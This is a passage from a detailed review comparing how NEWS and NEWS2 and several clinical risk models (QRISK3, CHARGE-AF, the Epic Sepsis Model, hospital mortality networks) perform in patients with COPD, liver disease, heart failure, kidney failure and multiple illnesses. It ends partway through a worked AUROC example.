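The largest comparison is by Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*. They calculated both versions of the score for every complete set of vital signs from 251,266 adult admissions to five hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth. The outcome was death in hospital within 24 hours of the measurements.

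They divided the admissions into three groups. The first had documented type 2 respiratory failure, according to the oxygen prescription form that the Oxford hospitals used. The second was at risk of it, according to diagnosis codes from the current or an earlier admission. The third was everyone else. The at-risk group includes patients with bronchiectasis, cystic fibrosis, obesity and some muscle and nerve diseases, as well as COPD. It overlaps with the first group, since about 80% of the patients with documented failure also had one of these codes.

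| | Documented type 2 failure | At risk | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,394 | 48,898 | 202,094 |
| Died in hospital | 11.4% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| **Original NEWS** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Sensitivity at 5 | 90.7% | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| Specificity at 5 | 57.8% | 82.4% | 93.6% |
| Positive predictive value at 5 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| **With Scale 2 for the whole group** | | | |
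| AUROC | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| Sensitivity at 5 | 80.9% | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| Specificity at 5 | 68.8% | 80.6% | 87.4% |
| Positive predictive value at 5 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The original score has good AUROCs in all three groups, though slightly lower ones in lung patients, but its error rates at the threshold of 5 differ much more. Among sets of vital signs that were not followed by death, the score would have set off a false alert for 42.2% in patients with documented type 2 failure, 17.6% in the at-risk group and 6.4% in everyone else. Among sets that were followed by death, it would have missed 9% in patients with documented failure, 22% in the at-risk group and 28% in everyone else.

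The group with by far the most false alerts also had the fewest missed warnings, as would be expected if its patients simply had higher scores overall. *A validation of the National Early Warning Score to predict outcome* (2017), the study from which Hodgson and colleagues took their data, is consistent with this explanation. The median score was 4 in patients admitted with COPD flare-ups and 1 in other acute medical patients, yet about 5% of each group died. NEWS doesn't give a predicted risk, so its calibration can't be checked in the usual way, but a score of 4 evidently doesn't indicate the same risk of death in the two groups.

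Higher scores explain only part of the gap. If they explained all of it, raising the threshold for patients with documented failure would make their error rates match everyone else's. At a threshold of 7, Pimentel and colleagues found a sensitivity of 73.9% in these patients, close to the 72.0% for everyone else at 5. But the positive predictive value at 7 implies about 180 false alerts per 1,000, nearly three times the 64 for everyone else. (The paper reports a specificity of 88.8% at this threshold, which would mean 112 false alerts, but that is inconsistent with the positive predictive value it reports.) The score is therefore also worse at distinguishing which of these patients are about to die, and the AUROC measures this part of the problem.

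The percentages understate the burden on staff, because sicker patients stay longer and nurses take their vital signs more often. Patients with documented failure had an average of 44 sets of vital signs per admission, compared with about 24 for everyone else. At the rates above, that means roughly 18 false alerts per stay for the first group and one or two for the others. In the first group, only about one alert in 40 was followed by death within a day. The score's sensitivity of 90.7% is useful only if staff still respond promptly after many false alerts.

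These figures are based on sets of vital signs, so the score may still have flagged a patient it missed in one set. Someone who scored 4 at noon and died the next morning may well have scored 7 at six in the evening. The Oxford wards were using a different early warning score at the time, so the figures also describe alerts that this score would have triggered.

### What the second scale traded away

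In patients with documented type 2 respiratory failure, Scale 2 reduced false alerts from 422 to 312 per 1,000 observation sets not followed by death within 24 hours, but increased missed warnings from 9 to 19 per 100 sets followed by death. Because death within 24 hours is rare even in this group (the figures imply about 12 sets in every 1,000), Scale 2 avoided roughly 95 false alerts for each additional warning missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden false alerts are on a busy ward, which the study couldn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues regarded the lost sensitivity as a disadvantage, since the purpose of the score is to find patients who are getting worse.

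In the at-risk group, Scale 2 lowered both sensitivity and specificity, probably because many of these patients were on oxygen with saturations above 92%, which count as nearly normal on Scale 1 but add points on Scale 2. In everyone else, Scale 2 roughly doubled false alerts, from 64 to 126 per 1,000, and hardly changed sensitivity. Nobody proposes using Scale 2 for those patients, but the study included them to show what would happen if staff picked the wrong scale.

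Scale 2 also did not improve the prediction of cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care in any group. However, patients with documented respiratory failure had only 18 cardiac arrests and 45 unplanned admissions to intensive care, too few to support a firm conclusion about that group.

The hospital records did not include new confusion, so the study isolated the effect of the oxygen scale rather than testing NEWS2 as a whole. The full NEWS2 adds three points for new confusion, so its sensitivity would probably have been somewhat higher.

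### The dispute over who belongs on Scale 2

Hodgson and colleagues had already warned that Scale 2 could miss patients who later died. They recalculated the admission scores from 2,361 COPD admissions using Scale 2 for every patient. Of the 123 patients who died in hospital, 62 had scored 7 or more on the original NEWS, and 27 of those would have dropped below 7. Among survivors, 291 of the 440 who had scored 7 or more would also have dropped below 7.

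In total, Scale 2 would have moved 318 patients out of the top category (a score of 7 or more), of whom 27, or 8.5%, died. This was higher than the 5% death rate among all the COPD admissions, so these were not all stable patients with low oxygen. But it was much lower than the 19% among patients who would have stayed in the top category, so the scale tended to remove lower-risk patients. Some patients who drop below 7 would also still get an urgent review. For a patient whose score falls from 8 to 5, the target is 60 minutes instead of 30.

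Bryan Williams, who chaired the college's groups for both versions of the score, replied that Hodgson and colleagues had applied Scale 2 to everyone with a COPD flare-up, when the guidance restricts it to patients with confirmed type 2 failure. He thought the study showed a need for better training. Smith, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2)*, describe this reply and give two answers to it. First, sensitivity fell even in patients with documented failure in the Pimentel study, which all nine of them had worked on. Second, they thought misuse was likely, because British Thoracic Society guidance suggests a target of 88% to 92% for most people with known COPD until the blood gas result arrives. An ambulance crew that follows this advice is already treating the patient as if he belonged on Scale 2. Gary Smith, the letter's first author, had served on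 the group that developed NEWS and on the one that reviewed it for NEWS2.

Williams was right about the guidance, but wards often did not follow it, as his critics had predicted. In its 2020 guidance, the college acknowledged that hospitals often monitored COPD patients on Scale 2 without evidence of type 2 failure. It repeated that this was incorrect and added that choosing an oxygen target and choosing a scale are separate decisions. The practice has also persisted in research. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) put every patient with confirmed COPD on Scale 2 and described this as standard practice.

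Echevarria, Steer and Bourke (2019), in *Comparison of early warning scores in patients with COPD exacerbation*, argue that everyone admitted with a COPD flare-up should be on Scale 2. They studied 2,645 patients at six UK hospitals, all with COPD confirmed by a breathing test, and 8.6% died in hospital. They calculated three scores from each patient's first vital signs after arrival.

| | Original NEWS | NEWS2 as the guidance directs | NEWS2 with Scale 2 for all |
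|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 5 or more | 74.7% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| AUROC for death in hospital | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Compared with the original NEWS, NEWS2 barely reduces the number of alerts in these patients when staff follow the official rule, but putting everyone on Scale 2 reduces it by about a sixth. The difference in AUROC between the two ways of using NEWS2 could be due to chance, but both did better than the original. Echevarria and colleagues also report that death rates among patients scoring below 5 were similar, at 3.1% under the official rule and 3.5% with Scale 2 for everyone, and that nobody with a low score died the same day.

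The death rates were similar, but the low-scoring group was larger with Scale 2 for all, so it included more of the patients who died. The percentages imply that about 23 of the 228 patients who died scored below 5 under the official rule, compared with about 35 with Scale 2 for all. Using Scale 2 for all therefore spared about 250 patients an alert on arrival but missed about 12 more of those who later died. Hodgson and colleagues and Pimentel and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether an alert on admission matters for a patient who dies days later, after nurses have taken many more measurements.

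Scale 2 lowered discrimination (AUROC) in one study and raised it in the other. Scoring patients' confusion explains part of this difference. When Echevarria and colleagues left confusion out of the version that used Scale 2 for all patients, its AUROC dropped to 0.68, so more than half of its improvement over the original NEWS came from scoring confusion. The remaining 0.03 may reflect the different outcomes in the two studies. Low saturation on arrival is a weak predictor of death during a hospital stay if many of the patients live with low oxygen. A fall to 86% on the ward is a better predictor of death in the next 24 hours, but Scale 2 gives it only one point where Scale 1 gives three. No study has tested this explanation directly.

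Echevarria and colleagues also object that their opponents relied on diagnosis codes, which mislabel some patients. Tirkkonen, Karlsson and Skrifvars (2019), in *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale*, avoided that problem by checking patient notes and blood gas results. They followed 886 patients in a Finnish hospital for whom ward staff had called the emergency team, including 104 with confirmed type 2 failure. Using Scale 2 for those 104 didn't improve the AUROC for the whole group, but it could hardly have done so because the other 782 patients' scores stayed the same. Among the 104 alone, the score performed poorly on either scale. This is weak evidence against Scale 2 because the group is small and everyone in it had already deteriorated.

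The best argument for Scale 2 may be that it could save lives by discouraging staff from giving too much oxygen, even while it ranks patients slightly less well by risk. Echevarria and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which patients with a presumed COPD flare-up were less likely to die if ambulance crews aimed for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92%. Studies that recalculate scores from old records can't detect such a benefit, because the staff treating those patients never saw the new score. Echevarria and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own study and call for randomized trials.

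For patients who score points for low oxygen on either scale, the college's 2020 guidance lets a clinician set an individual alert threshold and review it daily. The rules have not otherwise changed. The 2017 report was due for review in 2022, but in July 2026 the college's page on *The National Early Warning Score* still listed the December 2017 version as the latest. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a review of proposed changes by Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), again lists the reliance on "normal" physiology among the score's limitations.

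Most of this evidence concerns people admitted because of their COPD. The Hodgson and Echevarria data would not include the woman with COPD and a broken hip. Pimentel and colleagues' at-risk group would include her if her COPD was coded in her records, but it would also include a man with obesity and healthy lungs, and the published results don't report these patients separately.

### Liver disease, where the expected problem was smaller

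People with cirrhosis also have unusual vital signs. Their blood pressure is often low and their pulse fast, infection may not give them a fever, and they may breathe faster when liver failure affects the brain. Hydes, Meredith and colleagues therefore suspected that NEWS would do badly in liver patients. In *National Early Warning Score accurately discriminates the risk of serious adverse events* (2018), they tested the original score on vital signs from 2010 to 2014 at one large hospital in Portsmouth. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours.

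| Patients | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No liver disease | 0.879 (0.877–0.881) |
| Liver disease as the main diagnosis | 0.873 (0.860–0.886) |
| Liver disease as a comorbidity | 0.898 (0.891–0.905) |
| Cirrhosis as the main diagnosis | 0.824 (0.797–0.850) |
| Acute alcohol-induced liver injury as the main diagnosis | 0.927 (0.912–0.941) |

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients about as well in people with liver disease as in those without it, and slightly better when liver disease was a comorbidity. It also outperformed 34 other early warning scores in liver patients overall. Hydes and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use NEWS in these patients without changing its measurements, points or rules for calling for help.

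The paper's introduction gives AUROCs of 0.894 for death, 0.857 for unplanned intensive care admission and 0.722 for cardiac arrest. These come from an earlier validation in 35,585 unselected medical patients, so they are not results for liver disease. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.927 for alcohol-related liver disease, but the results section gives that figure for the narrower group with acute alcohol-induced injury. The AUROC for alcohol-related liver disease as a whole was 0.902.

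The number of points that the chronic disease adds probably explains some of the contrast with COPD. A stable patient with cirrhosis, a systolic pressure of 105 and a pulse of 95 scores 2, one point for the pressure and one for the pulse. The stable COPD patient on oxygen starts at 5. Two extra points leave a patient further from the threshold than five do, and many liver patients, especially those without cirrhosis, may have no extra points when stable.

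The results are least reassuring for cirrhosis, the group that prompted the worry. Hydes and colleagues describe the AUROC in these patients as slightly lower, but it is 0.055 below that of patients without liver disease. In the Pimentel study, the AUROC gap between patients with documented type 2 respiratory failure and all other patients was 0.048, and their false alert rates differed more than sixfold. The two studies used different outcomes, so the comparison is rough. The difference in false alerts may be much smaller for cirrhosis, but an AUROC can't show whether it is. The advice to leave the alert thresholds unchanged needs support from a comparison of error rates at scores of 5 and 7 between patients with cirrhosis and patients without liver disease.

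## Audits of risk models by heart failure, kidney disease and number of illnesses

Doctors also use scores that estimate risk years ahead, and hospitals run machine learning models on patients' records. Researchers have tested several of these scores and models in people with heart failure, kidney failure or many illnesses at once. They usually measured discrimination, and less often calibration. Some results that seem to be about chronic disease actually come from patients grouped by reason for admission, or from comparisons between whole hospitals.

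### Heart failure and two heart scores

*Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested two scores in people who already had heart failure. CHARGE-AF estimates the chance of developing atrial fibrillation within five years. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) estimate the chance of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years, and US guidelines at the time recommended using them to decide who should consider a cholesterol-lowering drug.

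The team used three datasets: Explorys, which pools health records from many US health systems; the records of Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital network; and UK Biobank, a research cohort of British volunteers. The CHARGE-AF analysis covered about 4.8 million people in Explorys, 175,000 at Mass General Brigham and 445,000 in UK Biobank, of whom 3.7%, 1.9% and 0.4% had heart failure at the start. Heart failure counts as a comorbidity here because the team recorded it before follow-up began and then measured a different outcome.

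Kartoun and colleagues called discrimination weak if the concordance index was below 0.7, and calibration poor if the calibration slope was below 0.7 or above 1.3. They describe the slope limits as arbitrary. In both American datasets, CHARGE-AF had weak discrimination and poor calibration in patients with heart failure. Its discrimination was also much lower in people who had already had a stroke. The PCE had similar problems. Among white women, the largest of the four groups with their own version of the equations, the PCE discriminated about as poorly in heart failure patients as in women in their seventies, for whom the concordance index in Explorys was 0.58.

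A low calibration slope means only that a score's predictions are too extreme. Kartoun and colleagues treat a slope below 0.7 as a general tendency to overestimate risk, but a score could have a slope of 0.5 in heart failure patients and still predict too few events among them in total. The observed-to-expected ratio would show whether the score overestimates or underestimates risk on average.

The audit also doesn't report differences in sensitivity and specificity, the measures closest to treatment, for heart failure. The team calculated them for age, sex and race, at thresholds of 5% for atrial fibrillation and 7.5% for heart attack and stroke. The results therefore show that the scores rank patients with heart failure badly, but not how many of these patients the scores misclassify at a treatment threshold.

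Deaths from other causes could also matter. The team did not treat them as a competing risk, partly because few people died during follow-up (1.6% of the UK Biobank participants in the atrial fibrillation analysis and 0.3% of the Mass General Brigham patients). These figures cover everyone, and people with heart failure die at a much higher rate. The 0.3% also looks too low for patients with an average age of 61 and a typical follow-up of five years, so the records may have missed some deaths. Explorys had no dates of death.

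### How much of the gap is age

Heart failure mostly affects older people, and both scores perform worse at older ages. In Explorys, CHARGE-AF's concordance index fell from 0.72 in people aged 45 to 54 to 0.57 in those aged 85 to 90, and its calibration slope fell from 1.22 to 0.42. The results for people aged 75 or older, who made up 17.4% of the dataset, failed the same two tests as the results for heart failure patients.

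Age is the strongest predictor of cardiovascular disease, so much of a score's discrimination comes from ranking 75-year-olds above 45-year-olds. In a group where nearly everyone is old, discrimination depends on weaker predictors and would fall even if heart failure itself had no effect on how well the score worked.

Comparing people of the same age with and without heart failure would help separate the two explanations, but Kartoun and colleagues didn't do this. Their PCE result weakly suggests that age is not the full explanation. Heart failure patients in that analysis could be anywhere from 40 to 79, so their ages should have varied more than those of people between 70 and 79, which should have made them easier to rank by risk. The score ranked them no better. However, if most of the heart failure patients were close to 70, this result is little evidence against age as the full explanation.

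CHARGE-AF has another limitation, unrelated to age. Heart failure is one of its inputs and adds the same amount to the score of everyone who has it. This helps the score rank heart failure patients above other people, but not against each other.

The ranking is poor whether the cause is heart failure itself or age, so the cause hardly matters to a doctor deciding how far to trust the score. It matters more to a developer, because better measurements of heart function might help if the cause is heart failure, but building a model for older people in general might be better if the cause is age.

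### QRISK3 in people with several illnesses

Livingstone and colleagues' test of Britain's QRISK3 score is more informative because they reported results by both age and burden of illness. When they developed CRISK, a model that accounts for deaths from causes other than cardiovascular disease, they compared it with QRISK3 in 494,865 women and 473,392 men from British general practices. None had cardiovascular disease or had taken a statin. They grouped patients by burden of illness using a version of the Charlson comorbidity index that leaves out cardiovascular disease.

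| Group | QRISK3 concordance index, women | QRISK3 concordance index, men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Charlson index 0 | 0.861 | 0.824 |
| Charlson index 1 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Charlson index 2 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| Charlson index 3 or more | 0.754 | 0.695 |
| Aged 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| Aged 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| Aged 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |

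Discrimination falls by more than 0.1 between the healthiest people and the most ill. The fall is too large to be due to chance, even though only about 1% of people had an index of 3 or more (the 95% confidence interval for women in that group is 0.726 to 0.782). A single point on the index makes little difference, and discrimination was slightly better in men with one point than in men with none.

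Yet QRISK3 ranks the sickest women better than it ranks all women aged 45 to 64. The sickest women range in age from 25 to 84, so the score can still use age to tell them apart. Restricting the age range evidently reduces discrimination more than a heavy burden of illness does. Since people with several illnesses tend to be older and closer together in age, some of the fall in discrimination down the Charlson rows is probably also due to age. How much is unclear from the table, because it doesn't divide the Charlson groups by age.

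The calibration results matter more for treatment. When the analysis accounted for deaths from other causes, QRISK3 overpredicted in every Charlson group at the higher levels of predicted risk. CRISK overpredicted less, and CRISK-CCI, a version that adds the Charlson index to help predict death from other causes, overpredicted least. Fewer people also reached the 10% threshold for recommending statins with CRISK-CCI than with QRISK3.

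An audit based on discrimination alone would have given no reason to prefer CRISK-CCI to QRISK3. Among women with a Charlson index of 3 or more, the concordance index was 0.753 for CRISK-CCI and 0.754 for QRISK3. Among men in that group, it was 0.666 for CRISK-CCI and 0.695 for QRISK3. The extra input in CRISK-CCI corrected the level of the predictions but did not improve their ranking, and for men it seems to have made the ranking somewhat less accurate.

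Missing data is one weakness of the comparison. About 85% of people had no cholesterol ratio on record, and the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates. QRISK3 might perform differently for patients whose doctors have just measured all its inputs.

Auditing a model by number of illnesses can also hide its errors for individual diseases. *Scoping review of the use of multimorbidity variables* notes that other illnesses can affect cardiovascular risk by making death from another cause more likely, and that some also raise the risk of heart disease itself. QRISK3 has inputs for chronic kidney disease, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, but none for COPD, cirrhosis or cancer. It could therefore overpredict risk for people with several illnesses as a group and underpredict it for people with a particular disease it leaves out.

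*Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* (2022) found that QFracture, a fracture risk score, underpredicted fractures overall because the data used to build it had missed some of them. It overpredicted fractures in older people and those with more comorbidities, because many of them died before having a fracture. Raising every prediction to correct the overall underprediction would make the overprediction in these groups worse.

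Many of the same researchers later combined their work on the two scores in a report for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, *The implications of competing risks and direct treatment disutility* (Guthrie, Rogers and colleagues, 2024). They found that accounting for deaths from other causes reduced the overestimates for both heart disease and fractures but didn't remove them. CRISK-CCI still overpredicted in high-risk groups, and CFracture, the team's replacement for QFracture, still overpredicted in older people.

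### Death after leaving hospital, by illness burden and kidney failure

Hospital models predict events over days or weeks, so deaths from other causes have much less time to distort their predictions, but discrimination can still fall as illness increases. Chakraborty, Codella and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Knowledge in Deep Recurrent Networks for Adverse Event Prediction*, trained neural networks on insurance claims from Medicare patients discharged in 2011. One task was to predict unexpected death within 30 days of discharge. The models used the sequence of past diagnoses and procedures, along with hand-picked inputs such as length of stay and the Charlson index.

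The AUROC for predicting death was 0.80 for all patients. It was 0.82 for those with a Charlson index of 0 to 2, 0.74 for an index of 3 to 5, and 0.69 for 6 or more. These are comorbidity groups, since the index counts chronic diseases whatever the reason for admission. The model separated patients who died from those who survived less well in the groups with higher indexes, even though the index was one of its inputs.

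The definition of the outcome may have contributed to the fall in AUROC. Chakraborty and colleagues excluded patients who died after entering hospice care, on the grounds that their care follows a different pattern. Deaths in hospice are among the easiest to foresee, and most of them probably occur in people with advanced disease. Excluding them would leave a larger share of hard-to-predict deaths in the group with the highest index. A narrower range of risks among very ill patients could also lower the AUROC.

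The study also includes one of the few results for kidney disease. Medicare records show which older patients have end-stage kidney disease, in which the kidneys have failed and the patient needs dialysis or a transplant. The evaluation included 980 such patients, and the AUROC was 0.70 for them and 0.81 for older patients without the disease. The death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% and 2.9%, so they don't explain the gap.

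The gap could partly come from chance. A rate of 3.2% among 980 patients is only about 31 deaths. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.60 to 0.80, which only just excludes the figure for other patients. The true gap could be very small or nearly twice as large as the reported one. The result is a good reason to test newer models in kidney patients, but not a reliable estimate of the size of the gap.

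Chakraborty and colleagues also compared patients by the procedures they had undergone. The AUROC was 0.86 after one class of heart and blood vessel procedures, 0.71 after a knee replacement and 0.69 after mechanical ventilation. These groups overlap with comorbidities and reasons for admission but are distinct from both. People who have a knee replacement are usually fit enough for planned surgery, so the low figure for this group suggests that models can also fail in healthier patients.

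### Sepsis alerts: hospitals are not patients

The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. It comes with the records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. In the research letter *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) measured how well the first version worked at nine connected US hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 visits between January 2020 and June 2022.

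The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other symptoms in very sick patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill.

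That explanation is plausible, but the study compares hospitals rather than patients with and without a disease. Hospitals with many cancer patients may also differ in their staff, their use of antibiotics or how they record infections. The model could therefore perform equally poorly for all patients at those hospitals, for reasons unrelated to cancer.

Nine hospitals are also a very small sample for separating three factors that tend to occur together. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was barely better than guessing, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of visits involved the condition. These two hospitals accounted for 41% of all visits.

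The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across the nine hospitals, but only −0.21 without those two hospitals. The trend therefore comes mostly from the difference between the two and the other seven, and anything else the two have in common could explain it. The review doesn't list each hospital's rates of comorbidity and cancer, but those associations are based on the same nine hospitals.

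Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same places. But performance still differed between hospitals. The AUROC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two large specialist centers, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two sites that included community or safety-net hospitals.

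Wong and colleagues see this as support for the idea that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients. Another explanation they offer is that the model is better at detecting sepsis that is present when patients arrive than sepsis that starts during their stay. At the specialist centers, 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% and 72% at the other sites. This difference could produce the gap between hospitals even if comorbidity had no effect of its own.

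Comparing patients would help decide between these explanations, but the study's fairness audit covers only age, sex, race and ethnicity. The question affects many hospitals, since 731 were using the new version by August 2025 and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

Patel and colleagues' review includes some tests of other Epic models in cancer patients, with mixed results. A model that predicts readmission had an AUROC of 0.69 in 1,289 oncology patients in Pennsylvania, almost the same as its average of 0.70 across all studies. Epic's end-of-life index had a lower AUROC in people with metastatic cancer at Stanford (0.73) and oncology inpatients at Northwestern (0.71) than in older adults in the southeastern US (0.82). But each figure comes from a different health system, so the disease is only one of several possible reasons for the differences.

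### When the groups are reasons for admission

In intensive care, one model's ability to predict death varied much more by diagnosis than by race. The workshop paper *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) audited this model, which is meant for comparing units by their actual deaths relative to the number predicted. The overall AUROC was 0.92 and hardly changed with sex or race, ranging from 0.922 to 0.934 across racial groups. Across diagnoses, it ranged from 0.82 for cardiac arrest to 0.96 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin.

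These groups are based on the diagnosis for which patients were admitted to intensive care. The 0.96 therefore means that the model usually distinguishes ketoacidosis patients who are in danger from those who aren't, not that it works well for people with diabetes. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that this may be because many ketoacidosis patients are young and recover predictably once they get insulin.

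The two ranges aren't quite comparable either. The lowest and highest results will be further apart among many small groups than among a few large ones, even if the model works equally well for everybody. Van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge that some diagnoses may have few patients, and they would like to add sample sizes to their reports. The gap of 0.15 is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the contrast with race may be exaggerated.

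Calibration by diagnosis would be more useful than the AUROC for comparing units. If the model predicts too few deaths after cardiac arrest, a hospital that treats many such patients will look worse than it is. The audit reports that, at a threshold of 5%, the model flagged 86% of cardiac arrest patients and 1% of those with ketoacidosis, but a large difference is expected because cardiac arrest is far more dangerous.

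Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in a more recent study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They built a neural network to predict death in hospital within the next two weeks, with a new prediction every 24 hours. The data came from 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The team compared patients by the chapter of the international disease classification that included their diagnosis, which is much like grouping them by reason for admission.

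| Diagnosis group | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Respiratory diseases | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Cancers and other growths | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Health status factors, mostly palliative care | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The last column summarizes positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity and tends to be higher in groups where more patients die. The palliative group has the worst predictions of the five by AUROC but the best by this measure, so an auditor who reported only one of these columns could rank it first or last. Mortality is probably high in palliative care, so an alert there is often right, but the model struggles to distinguish patients who will die within two weeks from those who will live longer.

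Subasri and colleagues also tried adding disease information to the model. Adding 18 comorbidities from the Charlson index left the balance between diagnosis groups about the same. Adding diagnosis codes improved overall performance but widened the gaps between groups, which the team considered when choosing the inputs. The wider gaps would be a good reason to leave out the codes only if predictions got worse for the groups where the model performed worst, because otherwise the change would harm nobody.

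The Toronto data also show that a gap can change even when the patients' diseases don't. Doctors at one hospital changed how often they ordered two blood tests: BNP, which helps to detect heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps to rule out blood clots. After each change, the model's AUROC for respiratory patients fell by about 0.12. The D-dimer change also lowered the AUROC by 0.09 for circulatory diseases and 0.11 for cancers. Figures from an audit done before such a change would soon have been out of date.

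### A mostly null result, and an audit without disease groups

Not every model performs worse in patients with more illnesses. Hubel, van der Heijden and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Dynamic AI Models to Predict Quality of Life*, predicted which women with breast cancer would later have problems such as fatigue, pain or poor physical functioning. They developed the models on five groups of patients from several countries and tested them by comorbidity on 610 women treated at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 173 of whom had at least two other illnesses.

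For 12 of the 14 outcomes, the models ranked women with several illnesses about as well as they ranked the whole test group, judging by overlapping confidence intervals. They did worse for pain and breathlessness. Arthritis and lung disease can cause these symptoms, which may make them harder to predict from a patient's cancer history. The models included the number of other illnesses as an input, but it had little influence on the predictions, which depended most on each woman's earlier answers to the same questionnaire.

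The 12 null results are only partly reassuring. With 173 women, the confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap even if there is a moderate gap. The whole test group also includes the women with several illnesses, so the difference looks smaller than it would in a comparison with everyone else. The models were poorly calibrated, with all calibration slopes in the test group below 0.3 (the ideal is 1), and there were too few events to examine the calibration curves of separate groups.

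Other recent audits have the data for such a comparison but use different groups. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined three models that use clinical notes as well as numbers. One predicts the failure of a transplanted kidney from records that include the patient's comorbidities. The team compared its performance by age, sex and whether the donor was alive, but not by comorbidity. The model did better in younger patients (AUROC 0.96) than in older ones (0.93). Roller and colleagues suggest that muscle loss makes creatinine less reliable in frail patients, as it does in cirrhosis. If so, a comparison by age would miss younger patients with the same problem.

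### The gaps side by side

The last column of the table shows what kind of groups each audit compared. Only the audits marked "comorbidity" measured a performance gap between patients with more and less chronic disease.

| Disease or group | Model | Measure | Gap | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | CHARGE-AF, atrial fibrillation within 5 years | Concordance index and calibration slope | Index below 0.7 and slope outside 0.7–1.3 in two US datasets | Comorbidity |
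| Heart failure | PCE, heart attack or stroke within 10 years | Concordance index, white women | Similar to women in their seventies (0.58 in Explorys) | Comorbidity |
| Charlson index 3 or more, compared with 0 | QRISK3, cardiovascular disease within 10 years | Concordance index | Women 0.75 and 0.86; men 0.70 and 0.82 | Comorbidity |
| More comorbidities | QFracture, fractures | Calibration | Risk too high, though too low in the population as a whole | Comorbidity |
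| Charlson index 6 or more, compared with 0–2 | Medicare model, death within 30 days of discharge | AUROC | 0.69 and 0.82 | Comorbidity |
| End-stage kidney disease, compared with none | Medicare model, death within 30 days of discharge | AUROC | 0.70 and 0.81, with about 31 deaths in the kidney group | Comorbidity |
| Two or more other illnesses | Breast cancer quality-of-life models | AUROC | No clear gap for 12 outcomes; lower for pain and breathlessness | Comorbidity |
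| More comorbidity and cancer | Epic Sepsis Model, first version | AUROC | 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, lower where illness was more common | Whole hospitals |
| Cancers, compared with circulatory diseases | Toronto model, death in hospital within two weeks | AUROC | 0.77 and 0.86 | Diagnosis for the stay |
| Cardiac arrest, compared with diabetic ketoacidosis | Intensive care mortality model | AUROC | 0.82 and 0.96 | Reason for admission |

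## Comparing performance between groups without being misled

Most of the gaps in these audits are differences in AUROC or the concordance index. A lower figure for a group does not necessarily mean that the model serves that group badly. A model can estimate risk equally well for everyone and still have a lower AUROC in people with a disease, because AUROC depends on how widely risk varies among the patients being compared. The figure for a whole hospital also includes comparisons between patients from different groups, which the figure for a single group leaves out.

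### What the overall AUROC averages

AUROC compares pairs of one patient with the event and one without. With two groups there are four kinds of pair, because each member can come from either group. The overall AUROC is the average across the four kinds, weighted by how many pairs there are of each:

AUROC = Σ (E_g / E) × (N_h / N) × A_gh

E_g is the number of patients with the event in group g, and E is the total across all groups. N_h is the number of patients without the event in group h, and N is the total across all groups. A_gh is the chance that a random patient in group g who had the event scored higher than a random patient in group h who did not. When g and h are the same group, A_gh is the ordinary AUROC within that group.

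In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000 without it. The event occurs in 300 of the patients with the disease and 100 of those without it.

| Patient with the event | Patient without the event | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | Has the disease | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 32.8% | 0.72 |
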